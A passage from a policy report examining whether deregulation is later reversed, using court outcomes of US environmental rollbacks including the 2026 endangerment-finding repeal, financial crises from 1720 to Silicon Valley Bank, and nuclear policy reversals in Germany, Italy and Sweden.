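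Brookings had counted at least 143 significant deregulatory actions by then. Even if all 18 defeats came from that list, courts had stopped only about one in eight of those actions, not 95 per cent. Lawsuits are expensive, so opponents probably challenged the legally weakest actions first.

Davis Noll (2021), in *Tired of Winning*, followed the cases to the end of the term. She was litigation director of the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University and had kept a public list of the cases since 2018. She says the Brookings article used her figures, so the two win rates are not independent evidence. Her final data contain 278 cases.

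| Group of cases | Government wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 65 of 278 | 23% |
| Deregulation | 13 of 79 | 16% |
| Environment, energy and natural resources | 34 of 139 | 24% |
| Decided by Republican-appointed judges | 40 of 89 | 45% |
| Decided by Democratic-appointed judges | 24 of 151 | 16% |

The administration won 16 per cent of the deregulation cases, which was better than the 5 per cent in the early tally but still poor. One reason the rate rose is that many of the first cases concerned postponements, which agencies had often rushed out without public comment, and the government won only 6 per cent of those. The postponements mattered more than their short duration suggests, because companies start paying to comply once a rule takes effect. According to Brookings, companies that have already paid may lose interest in getting the rule repealed.

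Davis Noll finds little support for the administration's supporters' excuses that hostile judges or inexperience caused its losses in court. Agencies won less than half of their cases even before Republican appointees, compared with roughly 70 per cent or more before judges of the president's party in several earlier studies, and their results did not improve much over time. In the cases that judges decided, agencies lost 117 times because they had misread or exceeded a statute, 78 times for poor reasoning and 26 times for failing to consult the public properly. Some cases involved more than one of these faults.

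Environmental rollbacks were particularly prone to poor reasoning. Obama's agencies had often published estimates that a rule's benefits far exceeded its costs. An agency that repealed such a rule had to explain why giving up those benefits was worthwhile, and some agencies tried to leave the benefits out of the calculation.

The comparison with the usual rate of about 70 per cent is inexact. Davis Noll included cases in which an agency withdrew its action after being sued, which earlier studies could not do. Excluding these cases makes little difference, as the win rate is then 26 per cent. She left out cases that judges dismissed without ruling on whether the action was lawful, as well as executive orders and non-enforcement decisions that courts cannot review. Many such rollbacks stayed in place, so her figures describe agency rules better than deregulation as a whole.

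The 2020 election also contributed to the losses. Agencies appealed 38 per cent of the cases they had lost in a lower court, and nearly half of those appeals were still pending in March 2021. By then Biden's Justice Department had begun to drop appeals or ask judges to pause them. If Trump had won, his administration could have pursued those appeals and reissued some of the failed repeals.

### 2025–26: repealing the endangerment finding

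The second Trump administration has targeted the legal basis of climate regulation as well as individual rules. In August 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal the 2009 endangerment finding. It finalised the repeal on 12 February 2026 and published it six days later, ending all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The agency estimates that the repeal will save more than $1.3 trillion, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) reports that experts consider it the administration's biggest deregulatory step.

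The EPA's main justification for the repeal is legal. According to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency now argues that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. It relies partly on two Supreme Court decisions. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended Chevron deference, so judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. The EPA also argues that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone and that regulating them is futile.

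This kind of legal argument avoids some of the difficulties of the first term, because the EPA does not have to show that repeal does more good than harm if Congress never gave it the power to regulate. But misreading a statute was the most common reason for losing cases in the first term, and *Massachusetts v. EPA* is a serious obstacle. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, describes a potential conflict between the repeal and that decision.

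If courts accept the EPA's main argument for repealing the endangerment finding, the repeal will be much harder to undo than an ordinary one, because a later administration can replace an agency's policy but not a court's ruling on what a statute allows. Harvard EELP says future administrations could not then regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. Congress would have to pass a new law. If judges accept only the claim that regulation is futile, a later EPA could gather new evidence and issue the finding again. If they reject the repeal altogether, the finding and the vehicle standards would normally return at once.

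Seventeen health and environmental groups sued in the D.C. Circuit on the day of publication. A coalition that included 24 states, led by New York, Massachusetts, California and Connecticut, followed in March. *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (Martire, 2026) lists another 25 states that asked to join the case on the EPA's side.

The case then slowed down. In April the challengers asked the EPA to reconsider because it had relied on technical analysis it produced after public comment closed. The proposal had drawn on a report in which five outside scientists chosen by the Department of Energy argued that mainstream climate science was less certain than it seemed. A federal court ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the law on open meetings and balanced membership when it used the group. In the final rule, the EPA said it was not relying on that report and substituted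 a new analysis.

On 22 April the D.C. Circuit put off scheduling the main arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). In June, environmental and health groups filed another suit over the procedure used for the repeal, according to Chemnick's *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (2026). On 29 July most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. By mid-August the court had still not set a timetable, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation.

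Menton, who supports the repeal, suspects the challengers want the delay to keep the case open until a Democratic president could take office in 2029. They say they want the public to be able to comment on the new analysis. Both explanations could be true. If the case is unresolved in January 2029, a new administration could stop defending the repeal and start to reverse it, much as Biden's did with unfinished appeals in 2021.

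The administration has the opposite interest. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office when it loosened the permit rules under George W. Bush and is now at the law firm Bracewell (2026), said a win in the D.C. Circuit might "in some ways" be the administration's worst outcome, because it wants to reach the Supreme Court. A victory there would bind every later president. Analysts quoted in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) think the case is almost certain to get that far. All five justices who formed the majority in *Massachusetts v. EPA* have left the court.

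### Why the first-term record may be a poor guide

Few results are in from the second term. On 26 June 2026 the D.C. Circuit kept Biden's stricter limit on soot (King 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). Republican states and business groups had challenged the limit, and the administration had asked the judges to strike it down, which would have saved the EPA from writing its own repeal. In October the same court heard arguments about the EPA's postponement of deadlines under the 2024 methane rule. The judges seemed to doubt that the agency had acted properly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*.

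A dispute over climate grants shows how quickly an early tally can change. In September 2025 a panel of D.C. Circuit judges lifted an order that had barred the administration from freezing $20 billion of clean-energy money. Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact* reports that the full court reversed the panel in August 2026. A count made in autumn 2025 would have recorded the case as a win for the government. The case also concerned grants, not a rule, so it does not belong in a win rate for deregulation. Inside Climate News' *Trump 2.0 Environmental Case Scorecard* includes grant cases and rulings on temporary orders, so its totals are not comparable with Davis Noll's.

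The courts have changed as well. According to Inside Climate News, Trump's appointees hold 28 per cent of federal judgeships and three of the nine Supreme Court seats, and have embraced doctrines that give regulators a smaller role. In Trump's first term, the government won half the cases in which at least one judge was a Trump appointee, about twice its overall rate.

The end of Chevron deference is harder to assess. Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues (2026) report in *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* that the government has been winning about 50 per cent of disputes over the meaning of statutes, compared with about 70 per cent before. This should hurt agencies that rely on a debatable reading, whether to repeal a rule or restore one. Under Chevron, successive administrations could adopt different reasonable interpretations of the same law. Now a court is more likely to settle on one meaning.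 Some rollbacks will fail as a result, but those that survive on statutory grounds may last much longer than similar ones did before 2024.

The administration has also changed how it repeals rules. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum told agencies to repeal some rules immediately, without public comment, if recent Supreme Court decisions made them unlawful. An October memorandum cut the White House's review of such repeals to at most 14 days. Skipping public comment looks risky, because in the first term the government won only 24 per cent of the disputes about public comment that judges decided. However, courts could still accept the new legal justification, even though earlier shortcuts failed.

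Opponents are suing more often too. London School of Economics research found that challenges to federal rollbacks made up 20 per cent of American climate cases filed in 2025, compared with 13 per cent in Trump's first term, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump’s ‘Unprecedented’ Regulatory Rollbacks Fuel Surge in Protective Climate Lawsuits*. But opponents can sue only over actions that agencies have finished. Bloomberg Law found at least 17 economically significant deregulatory actions by mid-March 2026, while the White House had claimed 646 actions of all sizes by October 2025. The EPA also chose to keep some Biden-era rules. In September 2025 it decided to keep defending the designation of two long-lasting industrial chemicals as hazardous substances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

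### Coding the four turns

Each turn contained several changes with different outcomes. The codes below follow the main restriction that each administration loosened.

| Turn | Main layer | What brought restrictions back | Time to recovery | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–83 | Enforcement and staffing | Scandal, congressional investigations, new leadership and two statutes | About three years | Strict recovery |
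| 2001–08 | Agency rule | A court, which voided two of the permit exemptions | A little over two years | Loose recovery |
| 2017–20 | Agency rule | Courts, then a new president and Congress | Nine months for methane, 20 months for cars | Loose recovery |
| 2025–26 | Agency rule | Not yet known | Not yet known | Censored |

The first code is the most debatable. I coded it as a strict recovery because the statutes of 1984 and 1986 demanded more than the laws Gorsuch failed to enforce, and both remain in force. But enforcement has risen and fallen with later budgets, and anyone who gives that more weight would code it as a loose recovery. The noise programme and the whole-factory permit rule are cases of persistence.

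The second turn would count as persistence under the strict definition, because factories can still use the ten-year comparison. The third came closer to a strict recovery in 2024, when the methane limits and car standards were both at least roughly as strong as before. The February 2026 repeal removed the car standards again.

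## Does financial regulation tighten again only after a crash?

American environmental rules came back through courts, a scandal and changes of president. Financial rules seem to follow a different pattern, in which governments loosen them during a boom and tighten them after the boom ends in a crash, while the public is angry. If only a crash could bring financial rules back, supporters of a lost rule could do little except prepare for the next crash.

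### Ten booms and crashes

In *Regulatory Cycles*, Dagher (2018), then an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), looked for this pattern in ten financial crises since 1720. He started from Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber's list of the ten biggest financial bubbles; the two wrote a standard history of the subject. He dropped a government-debt crisis, the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s as economically unimportant, and the French Mississippi Bubble as too similar to Britain's South Sea Bubble. He treated Ireland, Spain and the United States in the 2000s as separate cases, and added the British crisis of 1825 because the list had nothing from the nineteenth century.

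His account of the ten cases, in brief:

| Crisis | What governments did during or before the boom | Did those in power lose it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1720 | MPs with shares in the South Sea Company let it set its own terms | Yes, Parliament expelled several members, including the chancellor | A century of enforcing the Bubble Act |
| Britain, 1825 | Parliament repealed the Bubble Act | No clear effect | Banking reforms |
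| United States, 1929 | Congress gave national banks more freedom to lend on property | Yes, in 1932 | Glass-Steagall, deposit insurance and the SEC |
| Japan, 1990 | The finance ministry lifted controls and cut supervisory staff | Yes, in 1993 | A new supervisor, but only in the late 1990s |
| Sweden, early 1990s | The authorities lifted caps on lending and interest rates | Yes, in 1991 | Closer oversight and more liberalisation |
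| South Korea, 1997 | The government reversed credit controls on conglomerates | Yes, in 1997 | Thirteen financial laws in one day |
| United States, 2000 | Congress made it harder for investors to sue for fraud | No clear effect | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
| Ireland, 2008 | Regulators adopted "light-touch" supervision | Yes, in 2011 | A more intrusive central bank |
| United States, 2008 | Congress loosened rules on banks and derivatives | Yes, in 2008 | The Dodd-Frank Act |
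| Spain, 2008 | Regional politicians controlled savings banks and land use | Yes, in 2011 | An overhaul of the savings banks |

Financial regulation usually loosens before a boom and tightens after a crash and a political turnover, though the new rules may not survive the next boom. In a short summary of his study, Dagher names 1825 as the only crisis not followed by a political turnover, but his longer account describes the political effects of the dot-com crash of 2000 as muted or absent. George W. Bush took office after that crash began and signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so tighter rules did not require another change of party.

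South Korea shows how hard it is to separate the causes. In November 1997 the legislature refused to pass a set of financial reforms. The country then accepted an IMF rescue that came with conditions, and an opposition candidate won the presidency on 18 December. Very similar bills became law on 29 December.

Supervision is difficult to measure, so Dagher relied mostly on other scholars' judgements of whether it had weakened. Staffing at American financial regulators fell from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s, as his theory would predict. But in Ireland the regulator's staff costs rose throughout the boom, while the government openly promoted light-touch supervision. Dagher also compared World Bank surveys of bank regulation from 2001 to 2011 and found that countries tightened their rules more when a banking crisis had cost the government more, so the size of a crash seems to matter as well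 as whether one happened.

### The Bubble Act

The South Sea Company had a monopoly on British trade with South America, but it did little trading and dealt mainly in government debt. In 1720 it bribed politicians to let it exchange most of the national debt for its own shares, whose price rose from £120 in January to about £550 in early June. New companies were also attracting investors, and the South Sea Company wanted to stop them. That June Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which banned forming a joint-stock company, a business owned by shareholders, without official approval.

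The Bubble Act, the most famous restriction of the period, came before the crash, at the request of the South Sea Company, which was at the centre of it. The company's plan backfired when the attorney general prosecuted three of its rivals, and investors panicked and sold shares of every kind, including the South Sea Company's. The company's bank failed in September. Dagher argues that the public's hostility to finance explains why Parliament kept the Act for the next century, and why in 1734 it also restricted short sales, which are bets that a price will fall.

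Another boom began in the early 1820s, when investors bought the bonds of newly independent Latin American states and shares in mining companies. One Scottish adventurer raised £600,000 for a country that did not exist. Members of Parliament sat on the boards of many of the new companies. When some legislators called for stricter enforcement of the Bubble Act in 1825, MPs with money in these companies resisted, and Parliament repealed the Act in June. Panic hit the market in the last three months of the year, and by the end of 1826 nearly 10 per cent of English banks had failed.

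The repeal came before the crash, so it can't have been a response to it. The repeal also can't explain much of the boom, because most of the boom took place while the Act was still law. Historians disagree about whether the Act still constrained anyone by then.

The rules that followed fit a simple cycle less easily. A law of 1826 let banks have more than six partners if they were over 65 miles from London. The public blamed the Bank of England for the crisis, and legislators thought that larger banks would be better able to survive a run. The law was a serious attempt to make banking safer, but it removed a restriction rather than adding one. Parliament never restored the ban on forming companies, and from 1844 founders could create a company simply by registering it. Under this report's definitions, the repeal of the Bubble Act is therefore a case of persistence, even though a severe crash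 followed within months. Dagher's cycle requires only that a crash lead to major reform, which covers more than recovery.

### Sweden's crash without a return to the old rules

Dagher considers Sweden the weakest fit among his ten cases. In 1985 the authorities removed ceilings on bank lending and interest rates, and credit grew faster than ever before. Office prices in Stockholm quadrupled between 1980 and 1990. When the boom collapsed, the banks' loan losses reached about 12 per cent of the country's annual output.

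The governing Social Democrats lost the 1991 election, but the new government did not bring back the ceilings. It rescued the banks with the opposition's support and tightened supervision. Sweden later opened its electricity, railway and telecoms markets to more competition. Dagher gives two reasons for the mild response. An unsustainable exchange rate had caused much of the crisis, and supervision had not weakened during the boom, perhaps because Swedish institutions were strong and corruption was low.

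If he is right, a crash leads governments to restore old rules mainly when people blame the crash on the removal of those rules. Sweden's voters and politicians had other things to blame.

### The problem with choosing cases by their crashes

Dagher was studying crises, so he chose episodes that ended in one. His sample therefore cannot show how often deregulation ends in a crash, or how often rules return without one.

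Suppose governments loosen financial rules 100 times, 20 of these changes end in a crash, and governments tighten the rules again after 18 of the crashes. A historian who studies only the crashes will find that 90 per cent of the changes were reversed. The rate among all 100 changes could be as low as 18 per cent if none of the other 80 are reversed, or much higher if elections or lawsuits reverse many of them.

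The finding that deregulation came before most of the crashes has a similar weakness. Most rich countries liberalised finance in the 1980s, so almost anything that happened there in the following decade came after deregulation. To show that deregulation made crashes more likely, Dagher would have needed to compare these countries with others that deregulated less, or to include booms that ended without a crash. His study mentions one law that would belong in such a comparison, a 1994 American act that let banks open branches across state lines. Economists broadly agree that it made banks safer by spreading their risks.

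*Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation* (Müller, 2019) uses a sample that does not depend on crashes: 221 elections in 58 countries between 2000 and 2014. It looks at changes in rules meant to protect the financial system as a whole, such as the extra capital that banks must hold against mortgages. During booms, governments were less likely to tighten the rules on mortgages and consumer credit if an election was near, but they rarely loosened them. Müller found no sign that governments were only delaying the tightening until after the vote, so it may never have happened.

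These results support part of Dagher's account, because politics discouraged caution in good times, even in countries that were not heading for a crash. But the effect was milder than in Dagher's ten episodes, where governments often dismantled rules outright. Müller did not track whether individual deregulatory changes were reversed, so his data do not provide a base rate either.

Governments sometimes tighten rules without waiting for a crash. During Spain's boom, the central bank worried that the economy was overheating and made banks set aside reserves against future losses. The reserves softened the first stage of the crisis but were too small to prevent it.

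### How elections could produce the cycle

Müller found no evidence that bank lobbying explained the election effect, and thinks governments were trying to please voters. In *Regulatory Cycles*, Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022) built a mathematical model of how this could happen even if politicians care about the public good.

In the model, a politician limits the share of a bank's money that it can put into risky investments. Suppose a bank has £10 of its owners' money and £90 of deposits. If risky investments lose 20 per cent of their value in a bad year, the owners' £10 covers the loss on £50 of them, so the best limit is 50 per cent. If they lose 40 per cent, the £10 covers the loss on only £25, and the best limit falls to 25 per cent. Bankers would prefer no limit in either case, since other people bear any loss beyond the first £10.

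Competent politicians know how large the losses would be, while incompetent ones know only what the public believes. Voters want a competent leader but can't assess the investments themselves, so they judge politicians by the limits they set. In optimistic times, an incompetent politician will choose 50 per cent. A competent one who knows that losses would be small might be too lenient and allow 60 per cent, so that voters can tell them apart. The incompetent one will not copy this, because the losses might turn out to be large. In pessimistic times, a competent politician who knows that losses would be large is too strict and allows perhaps 20 per cent.

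Elections therefore amplify changes in the public mood, making regulation too loose in booms and too strict after crashes. Almasi and colleagues conclude that political polarisation makes this worse, but there is some reason for doubt. In their model, voters who care more about party also reward competence less, which gives politicians less reason to go too far in either direction.

The model doesn't explain why the public mood changes. In the thermostat theory of public opinion, looser rules themselves create demand for stricter ones. In the model, demand grows only when people come to see finance as more dangerous, and a crash is the most obvious reason for that. In the American survey data that Dagher uses, confidence in banks fell sharply during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and again after 2008. It fell only briefly after the dot-com crash, which left banks largely unharmed.

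### The thrift laws of 1980 and 1982

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits from American savers and lent the money as long-term mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply in the late 1970s, savers moved their money to investments that paid more than thrifts could legally offer. Even without the legal limit, thrifts could not easily have afforded to pay more, because they were still collecting low interest on their old mortgages.

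Congress tried to help by loosening the rules. A March 1980 law began to phase out the caps on deposit interest and raised federal deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 an account. The Garn–St Germain Act of October 1982 gave thrifts much more freedom to make commercial loans. Meanwhile, their regulator cut the minimum capital they had to hold (owners' money that absorbs losses) from 5 per cent to 3 per cent.

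Many thrifts were already insolvent, and their owners now had a reason to gamble. They kept the profit if a risky loan paid off, and the insurance fund paid the depositors if it didn't. More than 1,000 thrifts failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion. Almasi and colleagues regard this as another example of the regulatory cycle, but unlike in most of Dagher's episodes, Congress loosened the rules because the industry was in trouble. High interest rates would have caused heavy losses even if it hadn't.

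The thrifts' insurance fund was insolvent by the end of 1986, but the government did not announce a full rescue until February 1989, three months after a presidential election. That August, George H. W. Bush signed a law that abolished the thrifts' regulator and required thrifts to meet capital standards at least as strict as those for national banks. The law also restricted their lending on commercial property and barred them from buying high-risk "junk" bonds. Bush had been Ronald Reagan's vice-president, so regulation tightened again without a change of party in the White House.

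Congress did not bring back the caps on deposit interest. The caps had contributed to the original problem by driving savers away, and few people wanted them back.

### From the 1999–2000 laws to Dodd-Frank

In November 1999 Congress repealed the parts of the Glass-Steagall Act that separated ordinary banks from securities firms. Coffee points out that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had already removed much of that separation by gradually relaxing it since the 1980s.

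A second law, in December 2000, exempted most privately negotiated derivatives from federal rules on trading and clearing. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Brooksley Born, who headed the agency that regulated futures, had warned in the late 1990s that nobody was overseeing this market properly, and had proposed tighter rules. The treasury secretary and the heads of the Fed and the SEC opposed her, and she resigned in 1999. Her proposal alarmed the industry, which lobbied for a law that would keep her agency out of the market. Dagher notes that her attempt to tighten the rules ended in looser ones, much like the attempt to enforce the Bubble Act in 1825.

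After the crash of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 brought these derivatives under federal regulation. Standard contracts must now go through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both. Dealers must also report their trades. These rules are stricter than any that applied before 2000, and they remain in force.

Agencies were slow to write the rules that Dodd-Frank required. By the end of 2015, they had finished 267 of the 390 and had not yet proposed 83. Banks also found ways to avoid the new rules. Coffee describes American banks trading derivatives through foreign subsidiaries. The futures regulator considered these trades outside its authority if the parent bank did not guarantee them. In December 2014, Congress repealed most of a provision that would have made banks move some of their derivatives business into separate companies.

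Dodd-Frank also restored some power to the states. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks had used preemption to exempt these banks and their subsidiaries from many state laws against predatory mortgages. Dodd-Frank ended the exemption for subsidiaries and made it harder for the regulator to override state law.

Congress never restored the separation of banks from securities firms, and a bank can own a securities firm even under the Volcker Rule. The case for full separation was weaker than the case for regulating derivatives. Lehman Brothers, whose failure set off the worst of the panic, was not one of the combined banks that the 1999 repeal allowed, but the insurer AIG nearly collapsed because of derivatives it had sold.

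### The 2018 easing and Silicon Valley Bank

In May 2018, Congress raised the threshold for the closest supervision to $250 billion in assets, which freed about two dozen banks from it, by Coffee's estimate. The law still allowed the Fed to impose stricter standards on banks with more than $100 billion, but in 2019 the Fed relaxed many of the requirements for banks of that size.

Silicon Valley Bank, with assets of about $209 billion, was one of the banks that benefited. Its customers were mostly technology companies, and most of their deposits exceeded the insurance limit. The bank had invested much of this money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Two other sizeable banks, Signature and First Republic,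 failed within two months.

The Fed's own review blamed the bank's managers, but also slow supervisors and the looser rules. It's uncertain whether the old rules would have saved the bank. They would have required it to hold more assets it could sell quickly, but few banks could survive withdrawals on that scale. The Fed's stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined crisis, might not have helped either, because at the time they mostly assumed falling interest rates.

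In July 2023 regulators proposed to raise capital requirements for large banks by 16 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The proposal carried out the last part of Basel III, a set of international standards that followed the 2008 crisis, so it was only partly a response to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. But it would have applied to banks with more than $100 billion in assets and made them count the kind of bond losses that had ruined Silicon Valley Bank. The banks campaigned hard against it. A 2024 revision reduced the planned increase to 9 per cent for the largest banks, and regulators adopted neither version.

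In March 2026 regulators withdrew their 2023 proposal on bank capital and issued a new one (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new version would lower capital requirements by about 5 per cent, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (*美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*, 2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026).

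Three large banks failed within two months, regulators proposed stricter rules, and three years later they were preparing looser ones. The failures' low cost to the public may help explain the reversal. The government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, but other banks, not taxpayers, paid for the guarantee through a special levy. A weak response would fit Dagher's finding that costlier crises bring more regulation. Politics also made stricter rules less likely. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, which ruled out a new statute on the scale of Dodd-Frank, and Donald Trump won the presidency before the agencies had finished their rules.

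Regulators have finalized other easing since 2025. In November 2025 they loosened a limit on how much the largest banks can borrow relative to their capital. In September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to average stress-test results over two years and to invite public comment on the tests every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) said the changes were meant to make the tests more transparent and capital requirements less volatile. Averaging does make requirements steadier, but it also makes them rise more slowly after a bad result.

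The Fed also plans to change the size thresholds. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that banks hope the Fed will link the thresholds to economic growth. EconoTimes describes a plan to update fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. Bowman argues that without such updates, growth and inflation push banks into stricter categories even if they have not become riskier. The threshold changes and the new capital rules are still plans, so they do not yet count as deregulatory turns. The changes that regulators have finished are a censored case, because they could still be reversed.

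### Europe's slower reaction

Coffee says Europe reacted more slowly because no single party or election controls the European Union. He adds that Europe probably did less than the United States to curb risk right after 2008, so there was less for the industry to attack.

The point about political control applies to EU rules better than to national ones. Ireland and Spain loosened supervision during their booms and overhauled it afterwards, much as the United States did. EU rules have also proved less secure since Coffee wrote in 2018. In 2024 and 2025 the European Commission twice postponed the part of Basel III that covers banks' trading, the second time until January 2027, because the United States had not adopted its own version. European lobbyists could argue for postponement by pointing out that American banks would otherwise have an advantage, without having to win over every government.

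### Coding the three turns

Each lag runs from the date of the loosening law to the date of the law that restored restrictions.

| Turn | Main layer | What brought restrictions back | Time to recovery | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifts, 1980–82 | Statute | Mass failures and a costly rescue | Nine years from the first law, almost seven from the second | Loose recovery |
| Banks and derivatives, 1999–2000 | Statute | The 2008 crash and a change of party | Almost eleven years for banks, nine and a half for derivatives | Loose recovery |
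| Mid-sized banks, 2018 | Statute | Nothing so far, despite the failures of 2023 | None after eight and a half years | Persistence |

The easing since 2025 is a separate, censored case at the layer of agency rules.

Both recoveries would count as strict if the coding covered only part of each deregulation. Thrifts' capital standards came back stronger in 1989, but thrifts kept much of their new freedom to lend. The derivatives rules of 2010 were also stronger than the old ones, but the Volcker Rule is a weaker substitute for the separation of commercial and investment banking that Congress had repealed.

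Little happened during most of the two long lags. Congress passed Dodd-Frank less than two years after Lehman Brothers failed, and the thrift reform less than three years after the insurance fund became insolvent. The chance of recovery in any given year was therefore low for most of each period and rose sharply after the crash. It probably rose in 2023 too. If regulators had adopted that year's proposal before the 2024 election, the 2018 turn would have counted as a loose recovery after about six years.

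## What do reversals of nuclear policy show?

The US tightened its banking rules after crashes that cost American voters money. But a nuclear accident in Japan was enough to make Germany and Italy undo laws they had passed less than two years earlier. Sweden had loosened its nuclear law at about the same time as Germany and Italy, and kept the change.

All three laws concerned political permission, meaning whether companies may build reactors and how long they may run them. Safety regulation separately sets the conditions a reactor must meet, such as backup cooling and trained operators, and it can stay the same when permission is granted or withdrawn. After the Japanese accident, a review for the German government found that German reactors were better protected against floods and power cuts than the Japanese plant had been, but parliament still voted to close them.

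### Germany, 2010–11

In 2002 Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens banned new reactors and gave each existing one an allowance for how much more electricity it could generate. The allowances amounted to a working life of about 32 years per reactor. Companies could move part of an allowance from one reactor to another, so no plant had a firm closing date.

Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition raised the allowances in late 2010, giving the seven oldest reactors about eight more years each and the other ten about 14. The opposition promised to repeal the change, and several states sued because the government had bypassed the upper house, where it had no majority.

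On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension of German reactors' operating lives, and the oldest reactors shut down that week. On 27 March her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed since 1953, and the Greens then led a state government for the first time. At the end of June the lower house voted 513 to 79 to close eight reactors at once and the other nine by the end of 2022.

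The extension had lasted about eight months. The new law was also stricter than the 2002 law, because it gave every reactor a closing date. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government let the last three reactors run a few months longer, and they closed on 15 April 2023.

### Italy, 2009–11

Italy once had four reactors. A 1987 referendum, held the year after the Chernobyl disaster, effectively ended the programme (Zampano, 2026, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*). Voters had formally removed only some of the payments and siting powers that construction depended on, but governments treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and the last plants closed in 1990.

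Silvio Berlusconi's government, elected in 2008, wanted nuclear power to supply a quarter of Italy's electricity. A law of July 2009 and a decree of February 2010 created a procedure for choosing sites and licensing reactors. An opposition party gathered signatures for a referendum to repeal it, and the Constitutional Court approved the referendum question in January 2011, two months before the Fukushima accident.

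Such a referendum is valid in Italy only if more than half the electorate votes, and none had reached that level since 1995. After the Fukushima accident, the government suspended its plans and then repealed most of the provisions itself. Berlusconi admitted he wanted to avoid a vote that would rule out nuclear power for years. The courts let the vote go ahead, and in June 2011 about 55 per cent of the electorate took part, with 94 per cent of them voting against the programme. The ballot also included questions on water services and on Berlusconi's protection from prosecution, so Fukushima was probably not the only reason for the high turnout.

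### Sweden, from 2010

Sweden also restricted nuclear power after an accident abroad, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. It held a referendum in which every option on the ballot led to a phase-out, and parliament decided that the last reactor should close by 2010. By that year only two of the twelve reactors had closed. In June 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace the remaining ten, one for one and on existing sites. The opposition promised to restore the ban, but it failed to win power that September.

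The Fukushima accident happened less than three months after the change took effect, but the government kept the change. The Social Democrats and Greens, who had voted against it, took office in 2014 without a majority. Their 2016 energy agreement with three opposition parties preserved the right to build replacement reactors.

Later governments went further. Since 2024 the law has not limited Sweden to ten reactors or to the existing sites. In June 2026 parliament opened more of the coast to reactors, according to the Swedish government offices (Regeringskansliet, *Fler möjliga platser för ny kärnkraft vid Sveriges kust*, 2026). That November, four parties preparing to form a centre-right government agreed to maintain the emphasis on nuclear power (Cunnane, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*, 2026).

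### Why Fukushima ended two turns and not the third

The German and Swedish changes had both been in force for less than three months when the accident happened, so the age of the laws does not explain the difference. A frightened German public could demand the closure of 17 reactors, which the government could order that week. Sweden's new law covered only future reactors, and no company was ready to build one, so restoring the ban would have had no immediate effect.

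Italy's law also covered only future reactors, and it was repealed. But Italian opponents already had a referendum coming, which forced a national decision three months after the Fukushima accident. German opponents had state elections within weeks. Swedish opponents had just lost a general election and had to wait until 2014 for the next one, when the accident was no longer a current issue.

Sweden's government had also reached an agreement with its most likely critics beforehand. The Centre Party, for decades the main opponent of nuclear power on the centre-right, had accepted replacement reactors in 2009 in a coalition deal that included support for renewable energy and ruled out nuclear subsidies. In Germany, the opponents were outside the government and had good reason to campaign on the issue.

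Three countries with this many differences are too few to show which difference mattered most. Sweden's case does show that a disaster abroad is not enough by itself to cause a reversal. The other two laws might have been reversed even without Fukushima, which may have hastened reversals that were already fairly likely. In Germany, the Social Democrats returned to government in 2013 and might have insisted on repeal. Italy's referendum would have taken place anyway, though perhaps with too few voters for the result to be valid.

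### Restrictions that later governments undid

In 2010, Sweden voted to undo a nuclear policy that dated from 1980. Several other countries have since begun to undo their own nuclear policies and are at different stages.

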